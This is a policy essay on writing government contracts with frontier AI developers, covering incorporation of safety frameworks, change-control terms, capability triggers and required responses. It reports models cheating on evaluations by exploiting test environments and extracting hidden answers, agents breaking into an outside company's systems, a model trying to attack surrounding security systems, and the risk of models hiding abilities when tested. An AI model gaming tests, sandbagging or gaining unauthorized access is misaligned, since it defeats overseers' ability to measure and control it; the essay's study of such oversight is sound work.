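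Incorporating the whole document can also bring in terms that weaken the duties. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the company's published safety goals as "not hard commitments," and an agency that incorporated the policy would incorporate that disclaimer too. The policy also makes a member of Anthropic's staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application." Anthropic could argue that the agency had agreed to let that officer decide what the duties mean. The policy also lets the company amend it, with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposing changes and the board approving them. An agency that adopted the whole document might therefore have accepted the supplier's power to rewrite it.

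Copying selected duties into the contract avoids these problems but takes more work. Anthropic promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, roughly once a year, a third-party review of whether it followed its main procedures. A drafter can turn both into dated terms fairly easily. The promise of outside review for the risk reports is harder to use, because it applies only when a report covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted," and Anthropic largely decides whether those conditions hold. Both phrases are vague without their definitions, but copying the definitions into the contract would make the duty depend on the developer's judgment. A new condition would be better, such as outside review of every report that the developer publishes with redactions.

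The easiest requirement to check is merely having a framework, which an officer can confirm in minutes. A developer that already has one is unlikely to object. But this requirement doesn't bind the developer to anything in the framework, and for the largest developers it repeats what California law already demands. It is useful mainly as a condition of eligibility, to screen out companies without a framework.

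For the invented contract, the drafter should copy the selected duties into Attachment 1 and put the full framework in Attachment 2, to be used only to interpret terms that Attachment 1 leaves undefined. If the two conflict, Attachment 1 should prevail.

### What happened to Anthropic's pause pledge

If the contract refers to the developer's framework, the drafter has to decide which version is binding. Anthropic's policy shows how much that choice can matter.

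Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It promises to delay development and deployment only for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and only if it has a clear lead or has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

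Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more positively. They point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and they prefer candor about constraints to a promise the company would not keep. The old pledge was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. A contracting officer needs to know which text applied on the day of an alleged breach, but does not have to settle whether the change itself broke a commitment.

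Suppose the invented contract had begun on January 1, 2026, and the developer's framework had changed as Anthropic's did. If the contract had bound the developer to its framework "as amended," the pledge would have disappeared in the eighth week without the agency's signature. If the contract had frozen the January version, the agency would have kept the pledge, including its footnote, but gained no right to the risk reports Anthropic introduced in version 3.0. It would also have held the developer to a document the company's staff no longer used.

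Four more versions followed by July, and not all of their changes are easy to classify. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records some clear improvements, such as the April change that let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, request external review of the risk reports. In July, Anthropic narrowed its promise of fully unredacted reports from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees, though it gave a security reason for doing so.

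A change in May was harder to judge. Version 3.0 set the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons at models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The revision sets it at models that can replace expertise a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit from a small number of world-leading specialists. This seems like a higher bar, but Anthropic describes it as a better match to the threat. A contracting officer would need a specialist to determine whether the change weakened the policy.

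### A change-control term

A drafter can fix the copied duties at award and still let the developer revise its framework. This invented term does that for the $12 million contract:

1. The duties in Attachment 1 bind the contractor for the full term, despite any later change to its framework.
2. At least 30 days before a new version of the framework takes effect, the contractor shall deliver the new version to the contracting officer, with a comparison marked up against Attachment 2 and a table of any provisions that differ from the duties in Attachment 1.
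3. If an urgent safety problem makes 30 days' notice impossible, the contractor shall deliver these documents within 2 business days after the change.
4. A change weakens a duty if it raises a threshold, removes or reduces a test or safeguard, lengthens a deadline, narrows who receives a report, or turns a duty into an aim.
5. No weakening applies to this contract until the contracting officer signs a modification. Silence is not consent. If the parties disagree about whether a change is a weakening, Attachment 1 continues to apply unchanged until they resolve the disagreement.
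6. The contractor may adopt stricter practices without consent. Doing so creates no new duty under this contract unless both parties sign a modification.

The requirement for 30 days' notice goes beyond current practice. Anthropic promises to publish an updated policy on or before the day it takes effect, which could mean no advance notice. The requirement for a marked-up comparison is closer to current practice. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists a comparison beside versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not beside version 3.0, the complete rewrite that dropped the pledge. Because a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, paragraph 2 also requires a table.

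Suppliers may find the consent requirement familiar. A 2018 GSA rule on commercial license agreements let a supplier revise minor terms on its own but required a signed modification for a change that reduced the level of service or the government's rights.

The agency's consent affects only its own contract, and some duties are hard to keep for one customer alone. If the developer cancels its annual outside review, it is unlikely to commission one just for this agency. For that case, the drafter could give the agency a right to end the contract and recover $1 million for each unused month.

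### Does enforcement teach a developer to promise less?

Paragraph 6 of the invented term is there because of the objection to the whole approach that a developer who has to pay for breaking its own framework can reduce its exposure by promising less.

California's SB 53 gives developers an incentive to promise less in their frameworks. The California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue. The law lists subjects that the framework must cover but leaves much of the content to the developer. A company that promised quarterly tests and missed two could therefore face penalties that it would have avoided by promising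 only one test a year.

The penalties also do not stop a developer from changing its promises. According to the National Law Review, a developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it within 30 days of a material change. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) credits the law with making developers accountable for their commitments but argues that transparency alone is not enough.

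There is little evidence so far that penalties have made developers promise less. Anthropic's decision to keep its legal compliance document separate from its voluntary policy fits the objection, since the company can now put its more ambitious plans in the voluntary policy, which SB 53 may not cover. But Anthropic supported SB 53, and it says the voluntary policy should be free to go beyond what regulation requires.

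Anthropic had also loosened commitments before the law existed, when it faced no threat of a fine. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing, which is a reasonable motive.

California's penalties may also be too small to have much influence. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer at the law's $500 million revenue threshold. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. They also removed a requirement for third-party audits, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* concluded that detecting a broken promise would depend almost entirely on whistleblowers.

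A federal contract could give the developer a stronger incentive to promise less. The hypothetical contract's price is twelve times California's maximum penalty for one violation, and an officer who inspects deliverables is more likely to notice a failure. If the developer responded by weakening its public framework, its other customers would also be worse off.

An agency can respond by setting minimum duties in the contract itself. If it writes the cyber test and the nine safeguards into Attachment 1, the developer still owes them after it weakens its framework. This works well for duties about the agency's own service, but the agency has to know what to ask for, and if it asks for little, the developer may do no more. It also doesn't fully remove the incentive to weaken the framework, because a developer that sees agencies taking contract terms from its framework may write the next edition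 more vaguely before the next negotiation.

An agency can reduce that risk by drawing its minimum duties from several developers' frameworks, so that no company can control the list by editing its own framework. It can also use an evaluation factor to credit stronger commitments, which gives developers a commercial reason to make them despite the legal reason to promise less.

### Customary terms in commercial purchases

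The agency has limited freedom to set minimum duties because access to a frontier model will usually count as a commercial service. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, explains that the Federal Acquisition Regulation directs agencies toward customary commercial terms for such purchases. To add a term inconsistent with customary practice, an officer generally needs a statute that requires it or an approved waiver.

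Before the 2025-26 rewrite of the regulation, these limits were in sections 12.301(a) and 12.302(c). The rewrite moved or removed many sections, and agencies began using the new text through their own deviations, which are approved departures from the standard regulation. A drafter should use the old numbers only as search terms and cite the text the agency has in force on the solicitation date.

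Several duties in the invented contract are arguably customary, because leading developers already publish frameworks, test models before release and announce policy changes. Thirty days' notice and a right to refuse changes that weaken the framework are harder to defend as customary, because developers give the public neither. The officer could look for large corporate customers that have negotiated similar terms, or seek a waiver that explains why the usual terms do not meet the agency's needs.

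A requirement about the service itself, such as nine active safeguards, will probably cause less difficulty than a general condition on how the supplier does business, because it describes what the agency wants to buy. This is a reason to put a duty in the performance work statement whenever it can reasonably go there.

### Duties that reach the whole company

Under federal procurement law, an agency may include restrictive conditions in a solicitation only to the extent that it needs them or a statute authorizes them. The contracting officer should therefore be able to connect each duty to the service the agency is buying. This is simple for a duty to test the version that agency staff will use. A duty to protect the model's weights affects the whole company, because the same weights may serve thousands of customers. But the agency has a direct interest in that protection, since a thief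 could study the stolen model for weaknesses and use them against the agency's system. A promise not to train a more powerful model would be much harder to justify, because the agency is not buying that model.

The best-known court decisions concern presidential orders covering many contractors. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington let President Carter require large contractors to follow wage and price standards because the requirement was closely enough connected to economical purchasing. In *Georgia v. President* (2022), another appeals court held that President Biden had probably exceeded his authority by requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Neither decision settles what one contracting officer may negotiate in one purchase, but a developer or losing bidder objecting to a company-wide duty would surely cite *Georgia*.

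Tillipman distinguishes governance from control. In her account, governance protects the buyer's ability to see what it is getting, test it, set limits on data and leave. Control begins when the government dictates how a vendor builds, operates and governs its own product. A better clause, she says, would keep testing rights, incident reporting and managed change, so the change-control term probably counts as governance, while a clause telling the developer how to organize its safety department would count as control.

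### When the seller does not control the model

Suppose the agency had instead bought a document-analysis tool from a small company that built it on the developer's model. The small company would sign the contract, but it could not inspect the model's weights or change the developer's safeguards. The usual solution is a flow-down, a term that the prime contractor must impose on its subcontractors or suppliers.

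Flow-downs work poorly when the supplier is far more powerful than the prime contractor. Tillipman calls this a "David and Goliath problem," citing a company whose product is little more than an interface to Anthropic's Claude. Under GSA's March draft, that company would have had to answer for Anthropic even if the two had only a standard commercial agreement. It could also have faced triple damages under the False Claims Act over matters it had no practical way to verify.

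The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA for a safe harbor. Under it, a contractor would not be liable if it failed to comply because a commercial model provider refused to change its standard terms, disclose proprietary information or otherwise cooperate. This would be fair to a small contractor, but it could leave the agency with no one to hold responsible. The provider would also have less reason to cooperate if its refusal excused contractors.

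A drafter can instead assign each duty to the company that controls the work. In the invented purchase, the small company could promise to forward the developer's notices within one business day, block agency access when the contracting officer orders it, and keep a record of its requests to the developer. For the remaining duties, the agency could require each offeror, as a condition of eligibility, to submit a letter signed by the developer. In it, the developer would promise the agency directly to run the cyber test, keep the nine safeguards active and deliver the marked-up comparisons, and would agree that the agency may enforce those promises. If the developer refuses to sign, the agency at least finds out before it spends any money.

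## Writing the trigger of an if-then commitment

In the invented contract, the developer must always keep the nine safeguards active, but it must block the agency's access only if a version in use scores 12 or more on the cyber test. The duty to block access is an if-then commitment, a promise that a stated finding about a model will lead to a stated action. The "if" part is the trigger, which fires when its condition is met. If the two sides can reasonably disagree about whether the trigger has fired, the agency will struggle to enforce the action, however precisely the contract describes it.

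### The if-then form

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained it in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In the basic form, if a model has capability X, its developer must have risk mitigations Y in place and must delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them.

His main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The trigger is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer with such a model may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store the weights only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. If the developer cannot meet both conditions, it should not deploy or even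 store the model.

Karnofsky put the numbers for his trigger in the endnotes. The malicious person has a college education but no deep expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months. A "substantial chance" might mean more than 10 percent. He left open how much damage counts as catastrophic. A contract drafter would have to move those figures into the trigger itself and add a threshold for catastrophic damage.

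Even then, nobody could run the test directly, because it would involve novices making and releasing a weapon. Karnofsky describes several substitutes, such as giving novices similarly difficult laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, or recording novices' questions to a human expert and checking whether a model answers them comparably. Most developers in 2024 used simpler tests, such as written questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on an easy test probably lacks the dangerous capability, but a model that does well may lack it too. A trigger based on an easy test will therefore fire early, and the developer will probably object to that during negotiations.

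The if-then form has an advantage in those negotiations, though, because a developer that thinks a capability is many years away gives up little beyond the cost of testing by promising to act if it appears.

Not every duty needs a trigger. In a second paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) reserves if-then commitments for safeguards that are costly or take long preparation. A developer can adopt a cheap safeguard as soon as the risk seems plausible, which is why the nine safeguards in the invented contract apply unconditionally. He also considers if-then commitments a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents.

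### Pairing a risk measure with a control measure

Karnofsky's "then" part can be as vague as any other promise about safeguards. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by making both the "if" and the "then" measurable. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator is a measurable sign that a safeguard works, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own, and the developer must pause development until it does.

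Both thresholds depend on the developer's risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must protect it at "security level 3" to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year. Any two of the score, the security level and the risk tolerance determine the third. To accept less risk, a developer would have to tighten its security or start the duty at a lower score.

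Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking scores to damage is still difficult. A contracting officer can check whether a model reached 60 percent without knowing whether 60 is the right threshold, so the agency's technical advisers should ask how the threshold was chosen.

Few developers have written thresholds of this kind. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the twelve companies they assessed at 10 percent or less for numerical risk thresholds. No company scored above 10 percent for measurable targets for misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules).

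The invented contract already has a test for each side of an if-then commitment. The drafter could write that a version scoring 12 or more on the cyber test may be used only if it blocks at least 495 of the 500 harmful requests, instead of the usual 475.

### What a trigger has to fix

A checkable trigger has eight parts. The table lists them for the cyber test in the $12 million contract. All the terms are invented.

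| Part | Term in the contract | Dispute it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Finding and exploiting software flaws without human help | Which skills the trigger covers |
| Test and version | The 40-task cyber test, version 1.0, including its instructions to the model, with a sealed copy at the outside testing firm | Whether the developer may substitute an easier test |
| Tools and effort | A complete run at each effort setting the developer sells, with its best tools and with misuse filters off | Whether a weak set-up hid the capability |
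| Scoring | A task counts as solved even if the model solved it by attacking the test system | Whether cheating counts |
| Deciding figure | The highest total from any complete run | Whether an average could hide a high score |
| Safety margin | A threshold of 12, where the agency's advisers think serious danger starts at about 18 | Whether the agency must wait until the danger is certain |
| Schedule | At least 10 days before agency staff can use a new version, and in the first week of each quarter | Whether the developer may postpone the test |
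| Declaration | The trigger fires when the contractor or the outside firm records the score, whichever is earlier | Whether the developer has to agree |

The term on misuse filters is there because a model that refuses to attempt a hacking task will fail it, whatever its abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's newest flagship model, refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden cyber help in one set of tests. It also notes that Astra's published hacking results came from a special access program for security work, not from the default version. If a contract required only "the model's score," the developer could run the default version and truthfully report a low number.

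The safety margin follows Karnofsky's advice to leave a buffer, so that the duty begins when tests suggest a capability is near. A wider margin gives the agency more time but makes false alarms more likely. The drafter should also ask for the current model's score before choosing the threshold. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical," the top level for cyber risk in its framework, in September 2026. In November it gave a second model the same rating, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. If an agency bought either model in December with the trigger "if the model reaches Critical," the condition would already be met on the first day.

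The declaration term matters because a trigger that begins "when the contractor determines" lets the developer control the date and perhaps the outcome. An outside tester helps only if it is free to report. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR (2026) noted that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on nonpublic information. It warned readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. The invented contract should therefore require the outside firm to send its scores to the contracting officer and the developer at the same time.

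### One model, three time horizons

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also shows how much the scoring rule and the deciding figure can matter. METR tried to estimate the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this is different from how long the model can keep running.

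GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, depending on how it treated the cheating attempts.

Suppose a clause reads, "The duty applies if the model's 50 percent time horizon reaches 24 hours." The clause does not specify how to score cheating, or whether the threshold applies to the point estimate (the single best guess) or to the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval (the range of uncertainty around that guess).

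| Treatment of cheating | Point estimate | 95 percent interval | Trigger if the point estimate decides | Trigger if the upper end decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Does not fire | Fires |
| Discard the attempts | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fires | Fires |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Fires | Fires |

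A developer that wanted to avoid the duty would argue for METR's standard method and the point estimate. The agency could answer that the developer's own model caused the uncertainty by cheating, and both positions would be reasonable. If the developer got the lower end of the interval written into the contract, the trigger would not fire even with the cheating attempts discarded, because that lower end is 13 hours and the threshold is 24.

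METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so that interval extends to 11,400 hours. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. If that judgment is right, a trigger based on the upper end would have imposed a duty on a model that did not need it.

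The 24-hour threshold is also a poor choice for this test. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so METR has very little data around 24 hours. The drafter should put the threshold where the test has plenty of tasks or choose a harder test. More tasks and runs also narrow the interval, but the number needed belongs with the acceptance criteria.

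How to score cheating depends on the capability being tested. If the agency wants to know whether a model can complete a long software project, a stolen answer is very weak evidence, and it is usually best to close the loophole and rerun the task. In a hacking test, a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown some of the skill that worries the agency, so the invented contract counts the task as solved.

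The choice will matter much more for some models than for others. OpenAI built a test in which a model could attack tempting targets in the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. METR believes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the contract fixes the instructions along with the tasks.

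### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Tools can change a result as much as scoring rules do. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by ARC Prize, is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals a model has to work out. It does not measure a dangerous capability, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* clearly compares one model under two set-ups. ARC Prize calls the software that connects a model to the games a harness.

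Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with another harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. A hypothetical trigger set at 80 percent would fire only with OpenAI's features. The higher-scoring set-up also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so a developer could not defend the weaker one as a way to save money.

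A trigger that specifies testing "at maximum effort" may miss a model's highest score. Astra scored 99.9 percent at the "high" setting and 98.6 percent at "max." With the standard harness, it scored 35.2 percent with reasoning set to "none" and 17.5 percent at "low." The invented contract therefore requires a run at each setting and uses the highest score.

ARC Prize reports both results because the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other measures how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. A safety trigger should generally use the stronger set-up. Campos and colleagues recommend that testers try at least as hard as the people who might misuse the model, and those people would have no reason to choose the weaker tools.

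A trigger that depends on the change from one version to the next needs both versions to be tested with the same set-up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news outlets, including TNW, widely compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent. Astra had clearly improved, but the popular comparison exaggerated the gain.

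### Using events as triggers

An event trigger depends on something that happens, such as a security incident or the arrival of a new model version. It is usually easier to check than a capability trigger because the officer needs only a record of the event and its date, not agreement on what the model can do.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, explained in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that it was becoming harder to write tasks that models would fail. METR had designed research tasks to take a human expert eight hours, and models already did roughly as well on them as people did in their first two hours. Painter suggested that developers might have to base some triggers on incident reports or on measures of how people use a model.

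Event triggers such as "new version" still need definitions, because a model's performance can change a great deal while its weights stay the same. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol retain its reasoning and condense long conversations. A contract that defined a new version by its weights alone would not require a new test after a change like that. The drafter can define a new version as any change to the weights, tools or default settings that the developer supplies to the agency.

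The definition of an incident can also be too narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks while it strengthened its training systems. If a contract for Astra had covered only "an incident involving the model supplied," the break-in would not have triggered any duty, even though OpenAI thought the lessons applied to Astra. The invented contract could cover any incident in which one of the developer's models gains unauthorized access to an outside system.

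An incident trigger fires only after something has gone wrong, and only if the developer notices and reports it. A capability trigger can fire before any harm, but it depends on a test that may be wrong. Two triggers can work well in sequence. In the invented contract, a new version triggers the duty to run the cyber test, and the score can then trigger the duty to restrict access. The officer can enforce the duty to test even if the parties later disagree about the score.

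### How triggers fail

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that a model may have seen test material during training, so it built a new set of 20 flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

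A trigger set at 50 percent still works when a model gets a perfect score, but the same test can't support a further trigger for a stronger model, because no model can score above 100. To address this, Karnofsky proposes "limit evals," the hardest tests of a capability that anyone could run in practice. If a model passes one, he thinks the developer should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability, since no practical test remains that could show otherwise. A drafter who wants a second, higher threshold should name the harder test before signing.

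The developer can also use contamination as a defense, by arguing that a high score came from memory. In the invented contract, the developer could rebut a score of 12 or more if its model scored below 12 on 40 new tasks written by the outside firm. The trigger would stay in force until the model did so.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) describes a November proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower values mean better prediction. GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test data, and Pachocki associates values below 0.8 with major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Under his proposal, developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could monitor AI behavior better.

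A contracting officer could easily compare a perplexity score with a limit. But OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so an outside firm could not reproduce them without OpenAI's help, and other developers use different data. Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity does not correspond directly to particular tasks, and that a model can become more capable by reasoning at length without its perplexity falling. For now, perplexity might give an agency an early warning, but it could not replace the cyber test.

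A model may also recognize that it is being tested, and might then hide an ability or behave better than usual. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR did not report that the model had hidden its abilities, and was somewhat reassured that the model's bad behavior was fairly overt. METR would be more concerned if a future model showed much less bad behavior, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

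A contract cannot solve this problem, but it can help the agency notice it. METR had access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a task, and the outside firm in the invented contract should have the same access. The drafter could exclude any run in which the firm finds written reasoning about deliberately doing badly, and require the developer to repeat the run. Excluding every run in which the model mentions a test would be a mistake, since capable models may do so routinely.

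Vague wording causes trouble even when the tests are good. Karnofsky quotes examples from early company frameworks, including "significantly enabling a non-expert" from Google and "meaningfully improved assistance" from OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues found "meaningful uplift" still in use in 2025, with no explanation of what counted as meaningful. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Researchers can measure it by giving one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then comparing the share of each group that finishes a task. A drafter could replace "significant uplift" with "the share of novices who finish the task is at least 15 percentage points higher with the model than with only a search engine," where 15 is an invented figure.

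Such trials are slow and expensive, and an agency with a $12 million contract will probably not pay for one. It can use the developer's own findings instead. A hypothetical term might read: "The trigger fires if the contractor states, publicly or to any government, that a version supplied under this contract has reached or may have reached the highest level for cyber or biological risk in its framework." This is an event trigger, and the officer can check it by reading the statement. However, the developer can avoid the trigger by saying nothing.

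Developers can also remove numerical thresholds when they become inconvenient. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, did not. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft thresholds on cyber tests. Stelling and colleagues do not establish why xAI removed the thresholds. The change-control term in the invented contract would protect a copied threshold from such a removal.

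Finally, a developer can keep a trigger from firing by not running the test. Seven of the twelve companies in that study scored 10 percent or less for how often they promised to test. Naver, a South Korean technology company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Only Anthropic's policy at the time scheduled tests by both calendar time and the computing power used in training. Campos and colleagues recommend both, because a model can improve after training through better tools and prompts.

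If the developer tests each new version and repeats the test every quarter, the agency does not need to know how much computing power the developer used. But under a schedule alone, a developer that misses a test breaches its duty to test without triggering its duty to restrict access. The agency might then have a claim for a late report while its staff continue to use a dangerous model.

### When the developer cannot rule a capability out

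A default trigger closes that gap by applying the duty unless the developer can show that the model lacks the capability. The government no longer has to prove that the model is dangerous, and the developer has a reason to test thoroughly and on time.

OpenAI followed something like this rule with Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, if a model "reaches a Critical capability threshold." For cybersecurity, a model meets this threshold if, without human guidance, it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general instruction.

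On August 7, 2026, OpenAI had not concluded that Astra could do either. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that early tests and expert assessments had led it to conclude the night before that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

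OpenAI then collected more evidence in expert-led tests, where Astra built an attack that escaped a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On September 1 the company announced that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. A contract that copied only the framework's word "reaches" would probably have triggered the duty that day, more than three weeks after OpenAI began to act. The agency could therefore have had less protection than OpenAI provided voluntarily.

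The Astra case is only partial evidence that a default trigger would work in a contract. OpenAI chose the tests, interpreted the results and decided that it could not rule the capability out. Its August announcement gave no scores and no cutoff. A less candid developer with the same results could have claimed to have ruled the capability out, and nobody outside the company could have shown that it was wrong. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for setting thresholds but hardly discussing the tests, which leaves outsiders to look for them in the reports that accompany each model. The framework may also change, since OpenAI was rewriting it in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

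"Cannot rule out" also has the opposite problem. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous capability, because a better prompt or a new tool might reveal it later. Read literally, the phrase would make the trigger fire for every model on every day of the contract. The drafter therefore has to define what the developer must do to rule a capability out for the purposes of the contract. An invented term for the cyber test could read:

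1. The cyber trigger applies to each version unless the contractor has ruled it out.
2. The contractor rules it out by delivering, on schedule, the complete logs of a run at every required setting, each with a score below 12.
3. A missing, incomplete or excluded run does not rule it out.
4. The trigger applies again if the outside firm records a score of 12 or more, or if the contractor states publicly or to any government that it cannot rule out its highest level of cyber risk for that version.
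5. If the trigger applies only because a run is missing, incomplete or excluded, it ends when the contractor delivers a complete replacement run with a score below 12.

Under paragraph 4, a statement like the one OpenAI made on August 7 would set off the trigger the same day, even if the model had scored 5 on the contract's test. This lets the agency benefit from what the developer learns in tests the contract does not cover. It also gives the developer a reason to avoid such statements. An agency worried about this could impose a milder duty when the developer volunteers the information.

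Paragraph 3 counts a missing run against the developer, who could otherwise gain time by failing to finish the test. Developers will object that a broken test server could then cut off the agency's access to a safe model. The objection is fair, and paragraph 5 only partly addresses it because a replacement run might take several days. But the developer controls the test server and can start early.

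## Writing the response that a trigger requires

Suppose that in the eighth month of the invented contract, the outside firm records a score of 14 on the cyber test, two above the threshold. The developer wants to sell this version and may have announced a launch date. The agency's staff rely on the model, and the program manager who would lose it is asking the contracting officer whether anything drastic is necessary. If the contract says only that the parties will "take appropriate measures," they will probably agree on measures that are easy for both of them.

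The parties can agree on a strict response more easily before signing, when neither side knows whether the trigger will ever fire and the developer still wants the contract. But they also know least then. The test might later show that one extra filter removes the danger, which would make a long block wasteful. The drafter can mostly solve this problem by making the response a minimum and letting a tested filter end the block.

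### The parts of a response

The earlier invented rewrite on pausing gave the contractor 48 hours to block agency access, but the developer could comply by blocking access for an hour and then restoring it. The term also doesn't specify when the 48 hours begin. A complete response settles seven things, shown here for the same duty:

- the action: block access to the version
- the scope: every agency account, including software that calls the model automatically
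- the deadline: 48 hours
- the event that starts the clock: the contractor or the outside firm records the score
- the evidence: the access log for all those accounts
- the condition for ending it: the outside firm reports that added safeguards have passed a stated test
- the waiver: who may excuse the duty, for how long and in what document

The end condition needs the most thought. According to OpenAI, a model like Astra could cause severe cyber harm either because a malicious person uses it or because it takes unauthorized actions by itself. The previous section suggested allowing a high-scoring version if it blocks at least 495 of 500 harmful requests, which addresses only misuse. The end condition should therefore also require staged tasks in which the model has a chance to attack something outside its assignment and doesn't.

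### What OpenAI had settled before its 2026 pauses

OpenAI restrained itself four times in the summer and fall of 2026, and the many details it published show how much of its response it had fixed in advance. It was working under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which OpenAI (2026) still described in May as the foundation of its approach. If a model reaches the Critical level for cyber risk, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

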